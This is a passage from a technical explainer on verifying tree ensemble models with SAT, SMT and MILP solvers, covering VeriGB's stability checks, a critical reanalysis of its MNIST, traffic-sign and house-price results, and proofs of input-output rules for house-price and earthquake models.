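The tree outputs 0 only if *a* is false, *b* is true and *c* is false, the only assignment that makes the clause false. With one such tree per clause, the ensemble's total equals the number of true clauses. If there are *m* clauses, the total can reach *m* exactly when some assignment makes all of them true. A fast method for deciding whether an ensemble's total can reach a given number would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

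In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025), Chandra, Gupta and colleagues use trees of this form to show that a more complicated property is NP-complete even for trees with four layers. Kantchelian and colleagues put −*m* in the "false" leaf instead of 0. A single false clause then makes the score negative, so the question becomes whether the score can be positive.

The trees in this argument have only three layers, and their features are in effect yes-or-no, so the problem can be hard even with shallow trees and simple data. It is easy when each tree has a single test, because the sum of the trees' outputs then splits into a separate part for each feature, and a program can maximise each part on its own.

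### One tree takes a single pass

With only one tree, a program can check a rule by visiting each leaf once, because there are no combinations of leaves across trees to consider. If a leaf's box overlaps the input range the rule covers, the program compares the leaf's output with the rule.

Checking a single tree's stability is just as quick. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest change to an input that alters the tree's prediction, in time proportional to the number of nodes. The algorithm walks through the tree and narrows the box at every test. At each leaf with a different prediction, it computes how far the input would have to move to enter the box, measured by the largest change needed in any one feature. For tree 1 and the input *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 4, the output is +2. The leaf with −1 is 1 away, since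 *x*₂ has to rise to 5, and the leaf with −2 is 2 away, so the smallest change that alters the output is 1.

A program could merge a whole ensemble into one tree and check it in a single pass, but the merged tree would need at least one leaf for every feasible combination of the original leaves.

### How many combinations there are

A balanced tree with *d* layers has 2^*d* leaves, so *B* such trees have

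$$\left(2^{d}\right)^{B}=2^{dB}$$

combinations of leaves. Devos and colleagues give the example of a small ensemble with 10 trees of 64 leaves each, which already has about 10¹⁸. For 100 trees with five layers, the number is 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

This is an upper limit, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that many combinations are infeasible because the trees test the same features. Kumar's earthquake model, for example, has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total. A binary tree has one fewer test than leaves, so the trees contain 2,280 tests, all on just four features. If the tests are divided evenly among the features, each feature has 570 thresholds, which cut its range into 571 intervals. Two inputs in the same interval for every feature get the same result on every test, so they reach the same leaf in each tree. The model therefore has at most 571⁴ feasible combinations, about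 10¹¹, and an uneven division would only lower this number.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for *K* trees with at most *n* leaves each and *d* features, exact verification of stability takes time of order *n*^*K* or (2*Kn*)^*d*, whichever is smaller. For a small, fixed number of features, the second expression is a polynomial in *K* and *n*, but it becomes impractically large when there are many features. A small greyscale image of a digit commonly has 784 pixels, and even a single threshold per pixel would divide the input space into 2⁷⁸⁴ cells.

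### Counterexamples are often quicker to find than proofs

The solver can stop searching as soon as it finds a counterexample. If one box in a thousand breaks a rule and the bad boxes are scattered evenly, a search in arbitrary order will check about a thousand boxes on average to find one. To prove that no box breaks the rule, the solver must exclude every feasible box, and when learned clauses are weak it excludes only a few at a time.

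There are exceptions. A counterexample confined to one tiny box may take as long to find as a proof would, and a rule that holds by a wide margin can be quick to prove. In the example, the trees' largest outputs are +2 and +3, so adding them shows that the total never exceeds 5, but checking the bound of 1 required a search. Queries tend to be hardest when the required bound is close to the model's true maximum.

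### Worst cases and trained models

NP-completeness means that some ensembles are hard to verify unless all problems in NP have fast algorithms, but it does not show that a particular trained model is one of them. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own proof, since models produced by ordinary training may be easy to verify in practice. SAT solvers are the best-known precedent for such practical success. Barrett (2019), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, writes that one lesson of the solvers that appeared around 2000 is that many real-world problems do not show worst-case behaviour. By 2006, according to Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, such solvers could handle industrial problems with millions of clauses.

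Even a model's size does not reliably predict how long verification will take. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained two random forests with 25 trees and a maximum depth of 20, one on clean data and the other on data with added noise. Both forests have the same upper limit of 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of branches, but their own tool took 42 minutes to check the first and almost 15 hours to check the second. They found that the first forest had fewer combinations because many of its branches were shorter than the maximum.

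The order of the guesses also affects the solving time. Sato and colleagues found that, for two of their properties, the time per solver run grew by a factor of 10 to 100 with each extra layer, but also varied erratically between similar queries. The choice of solver can have an even larger effect. Chandra and colleagues ran Z3 and a MILP solver on the same 44 queries about two 60-tree models, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The MILP solver solved all of them and Z3 solved none, even though the problem is NP-complete whichever solver is used.

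When a query times out, the verifier can split it into smaller ones. Devos and colleagues split the input range at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable, counting both halves. They then delete the unreachable leaves from each half and run the solver on it. In the two-tree example, either threshold on *x*₁ removes four leaves, while the threshold on *x*₂ removes two. After a split at *x*₁ = 4, only one leaf per tree remains in the upper half, and the total there is exactly 1. In the lower half, tree 2 always outputs −1, so the total cannot exceed 2 − 1 = 1. The verifier can split a half again if it still times out, and several computers can work on the parts in parallel. If time runs out before every part has an answer, each unsat result still proves the property for its part of the input range.

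## VeriGB and the stability of gradient-boosted models

VeriGB (Verifier of Gradient Boosted models) checks local stability. Given a trained model, an input and a limit on how much the input may change, the tool proves that the prediction is stable, returns a counterexample or times out. Einziger and colleagues published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in July 2019.

"Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models" describes VeriGB as the first work to verify gradient-boosted models. This is slightly overstated, since Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP method could already check the stability of two-class models. A model is stable within ε if the nearest input with a different prediction is more than ε away. VeriGB added support for regression models and models with more than two classes, and it used an off-the-shelf SMT solver, Z3.

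### Stability at one input, and the share ρ

VeriGB normally measures the distance between an input *x* and a changed input *x*′ by the largest change in any single feature, written ‖*x* − *x*′‖∞. A classifier $\hat C$ is stable at *x* if, for every *x*′,

$$\|x-x'\|_\infty<\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \hat C(x')=\hat C(x)$$

For a regressor $\hat R$, a model that predicts a number such as a price, the output may change by up to δ:

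$$\|x-x'\|_\infty<\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ |\hat R(x')-\hat R(x)|\le\delta$$

Einziger and colleagues call a model "ρ-universally" robust over a set of inputs if it is stable at a share of at least ρ of them. The word "universally" is misleading, because the model need only be stable at that share of the set. In the two-tree example, the inputs (2, 4) and (9, 4) both get a total of +1, and the model accepts both. With ε = 1.5, it is stable at (9, 4) but not at (2, 4). For this set of two, ρ is 0.5, but we can't infer from this whether the model is stable at a third input. In their experiments, Einziger and colleagues report the share of inputs at which VeriGB can prove the model stable, rather than fixing ρ in advance.

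### One query from start to finish

Take the input (2, 4) and ε = 0.5. The model accepts this input, so a counterexample would be a nearby input with a total of zero or less. The query combines the model's formula with the negated property and the limits on the features:

$$F_M\ \wedge\ s\le 0\ \wedge\ |x_1-2|\le 0.5\ \wedge\ |x_2-4|\le 0.5$$

Before calling the solver, VeriGB removes the leaves that no permitted input can reach. Here *x*₁ stays between 1.5 and 2.5, and *x*₂ between 3.5 and 4.5. In tree 1, both *x*₁ < 3 and *x*₂ < 5 are always true, so only the leaf with +2 remains. In tree 2, only the leaf with −1 remains. Of the original formula, the solver receives little more than

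$$w_1=2\ \wedge\ w_2=-1\ \wedge\ s=w_1+w_2\ \wedge\ s\le 0$$

The total is 1, the conditions contradict each other, and Z3 answers unsat. The model is stable at (2, 4) for ε = 0.5.

With ε = 1.5, *x*₁ can go up to 3.5 and *x*₂ up to 5.5. Every leaf is now reachable except tree 2's leaf for *x*₁ ≥ 4. Z3 returns sat and might give (2, 5), whose total is −2, or (3, 4), whose total is −3. The model rejects both inputs, so it is unstable at (2, 4).

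Removing leaves never changes the answer, because the limits on the features already contradict every removed path. It also takes little computation, because each test involves one feature and VeriGB only has to compare the threshold with that feature's permitted interval while it writes the formula. The technique also works when ε limits the sum of all changes instead of the largest one, because VeriGB can add up the changes needed to reach a leaf and remove the leaf if they exceed ε. But two leaves in different trees may each be reachable within ε while reaching both requires more than ε, so the solver still has to enforce the limit on the total.

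For a regressor, the solver looks for a nearby input whose output differs from the original output by δ or more. For a classifier with many classes, VeriGB splits the question. If the model puts *x* in class *a*, each rival class *q* gets its own query, which searches for a permitted *x*′ with

$$\hat R_q(x')>\hat R_a(x')$$

where $\hat R_q$ and $\hat R_a$ are the scores of the two classes. That makes nine queries for a handwritten digit and 42 for a traffic sign from a set of 43 classes. The queries run in parallel, and the first counterexample stops the others. A proof of stability needs an unsat answer from every one of them, so if no query finds a counterexample, a single timeout leaves the input undecided.

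### Disagreements at the boundary

The VeriGB paper defines stability for changes smaller than ε, but its formula also allows changes equal to ε. At (2, 4) with ε = 1, the definition keeps *x*₁ below 3 and *x*₂ below 5, so every permitted input is in the same accepting box and the model is stable. The formula also permits (3, 4), which the model rejects, so the solver reports a counterexample.

A similar mismatch affects δ. With ε = 1.5, the example's total can fall from +1 to −3, a change of 4. If δ is 4, the definition allows this change, but the formula counts it as a violation.

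Neither mismatch can cause a false proof. The formula allows slightly more inputs than the definition does and counts slightly more changes as violations, so if it is unsatisfiable, the model is also stable under the definition. A counterexample may not violate the definition if it lies exactly on a limit, but all other counterexamples do.

For whole-number features, however, the choice matters. The pixels in the digit images take whole values from 0 to 255, so any two different values are at least 1 apart. Under the strict definition, ε = 1 would permit no change, and every image would be trivially stable. Einziger and colleagues found many counterexamples at ε = 1, which fits the formula's version, where each pixel may go up or down by 1.

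Ties between classes pose a small risk in the other direction. The definition breaks ties by class index, so the prediction changes if a rival with priority equals the score of class *a*. The query misses this change because it checks only for a strictly higher score. Using ≥ for the rivals that win ties would fix this. Exact ties should be rare when each score is a sum of many fitted values.

### House prices, digits and traffic signs

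Einziger and colleagues ran VeriGB on a virtual machine with 36 processor cores and limited each input's check to 10 minutes. They used three public datasets.

The first dataset covers about 22,000 houses sold in King County, Washington, in 2014 and 2015, with 19 features each. The models had 50 to 500 trees with at most 3, 5, 8 or 10 layers, and all fitted the prices about equally well (R² between 0.84 and 0.88). For 200 randomly chosen houses, VeriGB checked whether changing the six floor-area and land-area features by up to 160 square feet could move the predicted price by $100,000. Models with fewer than 500 trees produced no timeouts, and those with 500 trees timed out on 16% of the houses. The query is easier than the size of the models suggests, because the other 13 features apparently stayed fixed, so every test on them had a known result and many leaves could be ruled out. The six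 areas could also change independently, so a counterexample may be a house whose floor areas are inconsistent with each other.

The second dataset, MNIST, contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Einziger and colleagues tested 20 images of each digit, 200 in all, with ε = 1, 3 and 5. Their definition gives each class its own sequence of trees, so a model listed with 100 trees appears to contain 1,000, of which 200 matter to any one query. The table gives their results as percentages.

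| Layers | Trees | Accuracy | Verified, ε = 1 | Timeout, ε = 1 | Counter-example, ε = 1 | Verified, ε = 3 | Verified, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87.9 | 16.5 | 0 | 83.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 92.4 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 24 | 21 |
| 3 | 100 | 94.4 | 39.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| 8 | 20 | 94.8 | 39.5 | 0 | 60.5 | 21 | 21 |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4 | 53.5 | 6 | 40.5 | 40 | 42.5 |
| 8 | 100 | 97 | 29 | 41.5 | 29.5 | 20 | 22 |
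| 10 | 20 | 95.6 | 39.5 | 0 | 60.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 96.7 | 53 | 8.5 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 46 |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3 | 15 | 60 | 25 | 10.5 | 11.5 |

Even the best of these models was provably stable on only about half of the images when each pixel could change by one step out of 255, a change too small to see. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) offer a likely explanation in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*. They rescaled the pixels to run from 0 to 1 and found that an ordinary boosted model for telling 2s from 6s placed almost all of its thresholds very close to 0 or 1. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so a tiny change can push many of them across a threshold at once. This fits VeriGB's results, in which most of the images that were unstable at ε = 5 were already unstable at ε = 1.

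The third dataset consists of about 50,000 colour photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, with 3,072 values per image. Einziger and colleagues used 860 of them, again 20 per class. VeriGB proved stability for 78% to 88% of these, depending on the model, and found counterexamples for 10% to 22%. Only about 1% timed out, even with large models. In one counterexample, the model classified an 80 km/h speed limit sign as a 30 km/h sign although no colour value changed by more than 3.

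A proof of this kind covers only small, independent changes to the colour values. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees on pairs of traffic signs and found that some of the models relied on just a few pixels. They warn that shifting the photographs by several pixels would completely ruin these models, although a driver would hardly notice the shift.

Einziger and colleagues also conclude that a model's confidence is a poor guide to its stability. In their example, a model classified an image of a 1 with 95% confidence, but after changes of at most 3 per pixel it classified the image as a 7 with 90% confidence. They do not report how often this happens. It can happen because the score measures how far the total is from the cut-off, which does not determine how far the input is from the nearest threshold that would change its classification. In the two-tree model, the inputs (2, 4)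 and (9, 4) have the same total, +1, but a change of 1 can flip the first, while the second flips only if *x*₁ falls by more than 5.

### What timeouts do to ρ

When a query times out, the input does not count towards ρ, although the model may well be stable there. The true share of stable inputs in the sample therefore lies between the verified share and the sum of the verified and timed-out shares. For the MNIST model with eight layers at ε = 1, that range is 53.5% to 59.5% with 50 trees and 29% to 70.5% with 100. Because these ranges overlap, the larger model could be the more stable of the two, even though its verified share in the table is much lower. At ten layers the ranges are wider, at 53% to 61.5% for 50 trees and 15% to 75% for 100.

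Calculating the share from the decided images alone would not fix this. Solvers often find counterexamples faster than proofs, so stable images are probably more common among the undecided images than among the decided ones.

The counterexample share is also a lower bound, because images that time out may have counterexamples the solver did not find. Einziger and colleagues observe that, for a fixed number of layers, more accurate models have fewer counterexamples. This is convincing at three layers, where the share falls from 83.5% to 60% with hardly any timeouts. It is less convincing at ten layers, where the share falls from 38.5% to 25% between 50 and 100 trees but timeouts rise from 8.5% to 60%.

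Timeouts also explain why the verified share rises between ε = 3 and ε = 5 in the four rows with the most timeouts. Allowing larger changes can't make a model more stable, because every input permitted at ε = 3 is also permitted at ε = 5. But solving times vary erratically between similar queries, so the solver can prove stability at ε = 5 for an image on which it timed out at ε = 3. The proof at ε = 5 also covers ε = 3. If both values were tested on the same images, at least 46% of them were stable at ε = 3 for the model with ten layers and 50 trees, although the table lists only 39.6% as verified.

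Two entries need caution for other reasons. For three layers and 50 trees at ε = 3, the paper gives 24% verified, no timeouts and 79% counterexamples, which add up to 103%. The verified share was probably 21%, the same as at ε = 5. The figure of 39.6% cannot come from 200 images, because any share of 200 images is a multiple of 0.5%.

The sample limits the conclusions further. With 200 images, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Einziger and colleagues also drew the images from the training set. Training has already fitted the boosted model's scores to these images, so the model may be less stable on new ones.

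A summary on the Bell Labs website, *Verifying Properties of Gradient Boosting Model* (2019), adds that shallower models are easier to verify. The MNIST results agree when the number of trees is fixed. With 100 trees, timeouts at ε = 1 rose from 0.5% at three layers to 41.5% at eight and 60% at ten. However, a model with 18 trees and up to 20 layers had no timeouts, so deep trees alone are not enough to cause them. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), which used a MILP-based verifier, found that verification time grew exponentially with model size, but could not determine how much of the variation between its tuned models came from the depth and number of their trees.

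### Are shallower trees more stable?

Einziger and colleagues conclude that models with shallower trees tend to be more stable, even at similar accuracy. On house prices, stability fell with each increase in depth from 3 to 10 layers. For MNIST, they compared five models with almost the same accuracy at ε = 1:

| Layers | Trees | Verified (%) | Counterexample (%) | Timeout (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
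| 4 | 100 | 53 | 44 | 3 | 95.6 |
| 5 | 65 | 52 | 47 | 1 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 40 | 52 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 95.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 39.5 | 60.5 | 0 | 95.6 |
| 20 | 18 | 27.5 | 72.5 | 0 | 95.8 |

Few timeouts occur here, so they do not distort the comparison. The first three models are about equally stable. The drops at 10 and 20 layers are about 12 points each, which chance would not easily produce in a sample of this size.

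But the number of trees falls from 100 to 18 as the depth rises, and that could be the cause instead. The larger MNIST table supports this explanation. With ten layers, going from 20 trees to 50 raises the verified share from 39.5% to 53%, as high as the shallow models reach. With 20 trees, going from three layers to eight raises it from 16.5% to 39.5%, and going from eight to ten leaves it unchanged. The results for these five models therefore don't show that depth made the two deepest unstable, though somebody choosing between the five should still avoid those two.

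Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's results for the same digits suggest the opposite. Of two boosted models with 95.7% accuracy, the one with 300 trees of five layers was stable on 68.6% of the test images, and the one with 50 trees of ten layers on 73.9%. The two studies are not directly comparable, though a general rule about depth should hold despite their differences. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani let the noise affect only one window of 5 × 5 pixels at a time, so that their tool VoTE could finish. They also used test images, counted an image as stable only if the model classified it correctly under all the noise allowed, and trained with a different library, CatBoost.

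Their other case study agrees with VeriGB's conclusion. Its models use six features to predict whether two vehicles will collide, and each feature could change by 0.05 on a scale that mostly ran from 0 to 1. For forests of 25 trees, the stable share fell from 50.3% at 10 layers to 29.6% at 20, although accuracy rose from 90.0% to 94.5%. For boosted models with 25 trees, the stable share fell from 40.4% at 5 layers to 34.0% at 10 and then hardly changed. With digits, by contrast, it rose from 74.8% at 10 layers to 83.7% at 20 for a forest of 25 trees.

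Andriushchenko and Hein made a broader comparison, training ordinary boosted models with 2, 4 and 8 layers on eight two-class problems. They used MILP to compute the exact share of test cases that each model misclassified or could be made to misclassify within ε. This error rose on four problems, fell on three and stayed the same on one when the layers increased from 2 to 4, and it rose on all eight when they increased from 4 to 8. The number of trees varied here as well, and part of the change reflects ordinary test error. On one pair of traffic signs, for example, the error went from 13.4% to 6.0% to 19.7%, while the ordinary test error went from 5.1% to 0.9% to 8.7%.

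The diabetes dataset in the same study comes closest to isolating the effect of tree depth. The three models had nearly the same test error (22.1% to 22.7%) and similar numbers of trees (18 to 27). The error under attack was 44.8% with 2 layers, 55.2% with 4 and 83.1% with 8. On this dataset, deeper trees made the model much less stable without making it more accurate. The test set is small, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap.

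*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) appears to contradict all of this in an appendix headed "Reducing Depth Does Not Improve Robustness", but the experiment there supports a narrower claim. On MNIST, ordinary models of every depth were far less stable than models trained specifically to resist small changes, so making the trees shallower is no substitute for such training. Depth could still have a smaller effect of its own.

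Two opposing effects of tree depth could plausibly explain the mixed results. A deeper tree tests more thresholds, so more of them are likely to lie within ε of a given input, which gives a small change more ways to alter the tree's output. But deeper trees can also fit the classes better and so widen the gap between the winning score and the others. Which effect is larger depends on the data. The evidence supports a warning against very deep boosted trees, particularly on tabular data, but it doesn't show that shallower models are always safer.

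### The number of trees

Adding trees to a model has the same two competing effects. On house prices, stability fell as the number of trees grew, because the permitted change in price was fixed at $100,000 and extra trees added thresholds without widening that margin. On MNIST, stability rose with the number of trees wherever there were few enough timeouts to see a trend. At three layers, for example, the verified share rose from 16.5% with 20 trees to 39.5% with 100.

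Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found the same on digits, where the stability of boosted models with ten layers rose from 65.8% with 25 trees to 78.8% with 100. On the collision data, boosted models became slightly less stable between 20 and 25 trees, while most of the forests became slightly more stable.

The comparison is cleaner in *Robust Decision Trees* because each smaller model consists of the first trees of the larger one. For each example, an attack looks for a small change that alters the prediction. The size of that change is the largest change to any single feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper reports the average over the examples. For ordinary MNIST models, this average rose from 0.033 with 20 trees to 0.072 with 200. It also rose for a dataset of spam web pages, from 0.010 with 10 trees to 0.024 with 100, but fell for a dataset of forest types, from 0.066 with 20 trees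 to 0.055 with 200. An attack may miss the smallest harmful change, so these figures overstate stability by an unknown amount, but the trends match those from the exact methods. More trees improve stability on digits but can raise or lower it on tabular data.

### What later work kept and what it replaced

Devos and colleagues removed unreachable leaves, ran a separate query for each rival class and used the same solver, as VeriGB had. But they encoded the trees as nested alternatives instead of full paths, and split the input range after a timeout. Their MNIST model had 50 trees and an accuracy of 97.3%. For each of 250 digits and each of the nine wrong classes, they checked whether changes of less than 10 per pixel could produce that class. Their method answered all 2,250 queries, whereas VeriGB had left 6% of images undecided on a slightly less accurate 50-tree model at a much smaller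 ε.

Splitting does not seem to explain the improvement. In a separate timing test on 50 MNIST queries, removing leaves shrank a model of about 5,000 leaves by 80% on average, and the solver then finished without any splits. VeriGB also removed leaves, so the gain must come from the shorter encoding, a smaller model, or differences in software and hardware. The results do not separate these, but model size may well account for much of the gain, since fifty trees with eight layers could have up to 12,800 leaves for each class.

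Devos and colleagues also used the solver's flexibility to pose a more realistic query. They let any pixel change by up to 75 but limited the sum of all changes to 3,000, and they required the model to give the wrong class a probability of at least 99%. The solver decided each query in 10 to 45 seconds. Most digits were easy to change into an 8, but an 8 was hard to change into any other digit, and the reverse was true for 1s.

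Einziger and colleagues had suggested feeding counterexamples back into training. Andriushchenko and Hein tried a version of this, using examples from a fast attack, and compared it with a training method that minimises a provable bound on the error. An ordinary model with four-layer trees, trained to tell images of 2s from 6s, had an error of 89.6% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Training on attacked examples reduced this to 15.1%, and minimising the bound reduced it to 3.8%. Minimising the bound moved nearly all the thresholds to between 0.3 and 0.7, where changing a black or white pixel by 0.3 cannot move its value past them. The error on unaltered test images rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

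For stability checks alone, researchers soon moved from general solvers to algorithms designed for trees. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) lists VeriGB among the tools that solve one specific task, and replaces the SMT solver with a search that can report upper and lower bounds on the output whenever it stops. Silva, another specialised verifier, also gives a usable result when it times out. According to *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021), it outputs a set of labels guaranteed to include every label the model can produce in the input region being checked. If the set contains only one label, the model is stable there. Urban and Miné report that Silva handled MNIST ensembles of up to 150 trees with ten layers, a size at which VeriGB would probably have timed out on most images.

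SMT solvers are still used to check less standard properties. In 2026, for example, Kumar used Z3 to check a complete boosted model of 100 trees against physical rules rather than for stability. In a more ambitious successor to the share ρ, Naik and colleagues count the sensitive inputs in the whole input space, so their result does not depend on the choice of sample.

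## Checking input-output rules over the whole input range

A stability check covers the surroundings of one given input, but many requirements have no such centre. "A house with at least 7,000 square feet never costs less than $500,000" applies to every large house at once, and it specifies only a region of inputs and a region of outputs. If $X$ is the permitted input range, $A$ the region to which the rule applies, $B$ the set of acceptable outputs and $s(x)$ the model's score, the rule reads

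$$\forall x\in X:\quad x\in A\ \Rightarrow\ s(x)\in B$$

The solver searches for an input in both $X$ and $A$ whose score lies outside $B$. One such input is enough to break the rule, so the formula needs only one copy of the model. A requirement that compares two unknown inputs, such as "a larger house never gets a lower price than an otherwise identical smaller one", needs two copies.

### Choosing the input range

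Whether a rule holds can depend on the input range. In the two-tree model, the rule "the total is never negative" holds if *x*₁ is at least 4 but fails if the range also includes *x*₁ = 3.9. A proof for one range also covers any range inside it, and a counterexample remains valid when the range is widened. Narrowing the range can therefore let a model pass a rule it would otherwise fail.

Sato and colleagues allow each feature to range from its smallest to its largest value in the training data. This is easy to automate, but a single outlier can stretch the range. In their house-price data, one feature, evidently the number of bedrooms, runs from 0 to 33. Setting each feature's limits separately also leaves out relationships between features, so the input range includes a house with 33 bedrooms and the smallest living area in the data.

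Kumar rounded the observed limits and left out two outliers among 7,291 sites. Peak ground acceleration, the measure of shaking, then ranges from 0.33 g to 0.57 g. One of the rules concerns shaking below 0.35 g, so it covers only 0.33 g to 0.35 g of this range. A proof of the rule over this range would not apply to a site with shaking of 0.2 g.

For tree ensembles, such a proof often holds beyond its stated range. Training normally places every threshold between values that occur in the data. An input above the largest training value therefore gets the same result on every test as that largest value, so the output stays constant beyond it. If a proof bounds the output over the full range of the training data, the bound then holds for all numerical inputs. The constant output may not be sensible outside that range, and Kumar treats everything there as extrapolation.

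### Three rules for house prices

Sato and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on the King County house sales data, which VeriGB's developers also used. The model has 100 trees of at most three layers and predicts the price from seven features. They used Z3 as the solver.

| Rule | Result | Solver runs | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living area of at least 7,000 means a price of at least $500,000 | broken | 822 | 1,061 s |
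| Every price is above $50,000 | broken | 1,097 | 707 s |
| Every price is below $10 million | proved | 1 | 0.94 s |

The first two rules needed so many runs because the program went on to map the regions where the model breaks them. A single run took about a second.

A random forest that averages prices could hardly break the second rule, because an average of training prices is never below the lowest one. A boosted model adds up corrections from many trees, and for an unusual combination of features, the negative corrections can accumulate and push the prediction below that price.

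### From one counterexample to an input filter

Sato and colleagues use the map to build an input filter, software that intercepts dangerous inputs and either rejects them or passes them to another program. Inputs near the counterexample usually break the rule too, so blocking only the counterexample would achieve little. The researchers therefore expand a box around it.

In the two-tree model, for example, let both features run from 0 to 10, and let the rule be that the model's total must not be negative. The model breaks this rule in two adjoining boxes, one with *x*₁ below 3 and *x*₂ at least 5, the other with *x*₁ between 3 and 4. Suppose the solver returns the counterexample (0.5, 5.5).

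The program starts with a box that contains only this point and tries to extend it by one step in each direction in turn. Before each extension, it runs the solver on the new strip alone. If the strip contains a violation, the program adds the whole strip to the box. If not, it leaves that side where it is and records that the strip contains no violations.

With steps of 1, the box soon covers *x*₁ from 0 to 2.5 and *x*₂ from 4.5 to 7.5. The next strip down, with *x*₂ between 3.5 and 4.5, contains no violations. A round later, the box has widened to *x*₁ = 3.5, and the strip, which widens with it, now contains violations near its right-hand end. The box expands to include the whole strip, even the part without violations. It stops growing when it covers *x*₁ from 0 to 4.5 and the entire range of *x*₂. Its area is then 45, of which 20 contains no violations.

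The violations form an L-shaped region, so a box that covers them must also include some inputs that don't violate the rule. The other extra inputs come from the step size, because a whole strip is added to the box even if only one corner of it contains violations.

To trim the surplus, the program cuts the box along the sides of the clean region it recorded. After each cut, it runs the solver on the piece without the original counterexample and discards that piece if it contains no violation. Cutting first at *x*₁ = 2.5 and then at *x*₂ = 4.5 isolates the violation-free lower left corner, and discarding it reduces the area from 45 to 33.75. If the program cuts at *x*₂ = 4.5 first, that corner stays in the same piece as the violations to its right, and the program can discard nothing. With seven features there are 14 sides and about 87 billion possible orders, so Sato and colleagues try ten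 at random and keep the best.

Finally, the program adds a condition that the input lies outside the grown box and runs the solver on the remaining range. If the solver finds another counterexample, the program starts a new box from it. In the example, the solver returns unsat, which proves that no violation lies outside the box. The filter therefore stops every violating input, though it may also stop harmless ones.

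On the house-price data, the first rule produced one box, which was cut into five pieces with 74% of its original volume. The box began at a living area of 6,977, although the rule applies only from 7,000, and it spanned the full range of several other features. A filter built from it would probably block many large houses that the model prices correctly. The second rule produced two boxes, both too small for the program to cut under the chosen settings. With a lower size limit, cutting reduced their volume to about 33% of the original.

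For rules about a single input and its output, a simpler safeguard is to let the model compute a price and then check the rule directly, which stops exactly the violating inputs. Sato and colleagues mention such output checks but prefer the filter because it acts before the model runs. This advantage is small if the model predicts in a fraction of a second. The boxes are probably more useful to developers, because they show where the model fails and where it needs more training data.

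### Time, trees and layers

Sato and colleagues then retrained the model with different numbers of trees and gave the solver 24 hours to check each rule. For the rule that the model satisfied, the solver took 0.94 seconds with 100 trees, 2.1 seconds with 160 and 648 seconds with 200. It took about 20 hours with 320 trees and exceeded the limit with 330.

One possible reason for the flat start is that, with few trees, even the sum of every tree's largest output may stay below $10 million, so the proof needs almost no search. More trees raise that sum, and the solver then has to rule out combinations of leaves.

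Proof time for this rule rose more steadily with extra layers. With 100 trees, the proof took 15 seconds at five layers, 4,544 seconds at ten and 55,320 seconds at 14, and it timed out at 15 layers. From five layers to 14, the time grew by an average factor of about 2.5 per layer.

Mapping the violations of the other two rules took far longer. With four layers, the first of these rules took 4.7 hours and the second took 15, and with five layers neither finished in time. With three layers, mapping was feasible up to 250 trees for the first rule and 180 for the second. Larger steps and less cutting raised the second rule's limit to 220 trees, but at 180 trees the resulting boxes had almost three times the volume.

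The number of features predicted running time less reliably. The first rule took over nine hours with 13 features and less than seven minutes with 14, while the proof of the third rule took under a second with anywhere from 2 to 18 features. Sato and colleagues conclude that their method is practical below about 200 trees and five layers. This limit applies to the complete map, but a single proof can succeed on much deeper trees, as the 14-layer result shows.

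### Earthquake rules

Kumar applied the same kind of query to the Christchurch earthquake models, which predict lateral spreading from four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest river bank or other open face, ground slope and peak ground acceleration. Three of the four rules limit the prediction in a fixed region, and the fourth compares pairs of inputs. A model must not predict spreading

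- if the groundwater is deeper than 5 m (the groundwater rule);
- if the site is more than 2.5 km from an open face and the shaking is below 0.35 g (the distance rule);
- if, in addition, the slope is below 0.1% (the flat-ground rule).

The flat-ground rule follows from the distance rule. Kumar includes it to see whether a model that fails the distance rule also fails where spreading is least plausible.

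The main XGBoost model broke all three rules at points just inside the regions they cover. It predicted spreading with 52% probability at a groundwater depth of 5.001 m, and with 54% probability at 2.501 km from an open face, on almost flat ground with shaking of 0.33 g. The solver found each counterexample in less than a second. For the explainable boosting machine, whose lookup tables produce a much longer formula, finding a counterexample to the distance rule took 1,331 seconds.

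These times are weak evidence of how long a proof would take, because every answer for the three region rules on an XGBoost model was a counterexample.

Kumar then retrained the models under monotone constraints, which prevent the score from falling, or from rising, as a chosen feature increases.

| Model | Test accuracy | Groundwater | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.5% | broken | broken | broken |
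| XGBoost, three features constrained | 69.3% | broken | broken | broken |
| Explainable boosting machine | 80.1% | broken | broken | broken |
| Same, shaking constrained | 70.5% | broken | broken | broken |
| Same, all four features constrained | 67.2% | broken | proved | proved |

The constrained XGBoost model lost 13 percentage points of accuracy and still broke every region rule. A monotone constraint fixes the direction in which a feature moves the score, but not its value. For example, the score may fall as the groundwater gets deeper but still be positive at 5 m if the site is close enough to a river.

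Since 58% of the sites did not spread, a baseline model that always predicts "no spreading" would be about 58% accurate and would satisfy all the rules. The last model in the table is only about nine points more accurate.

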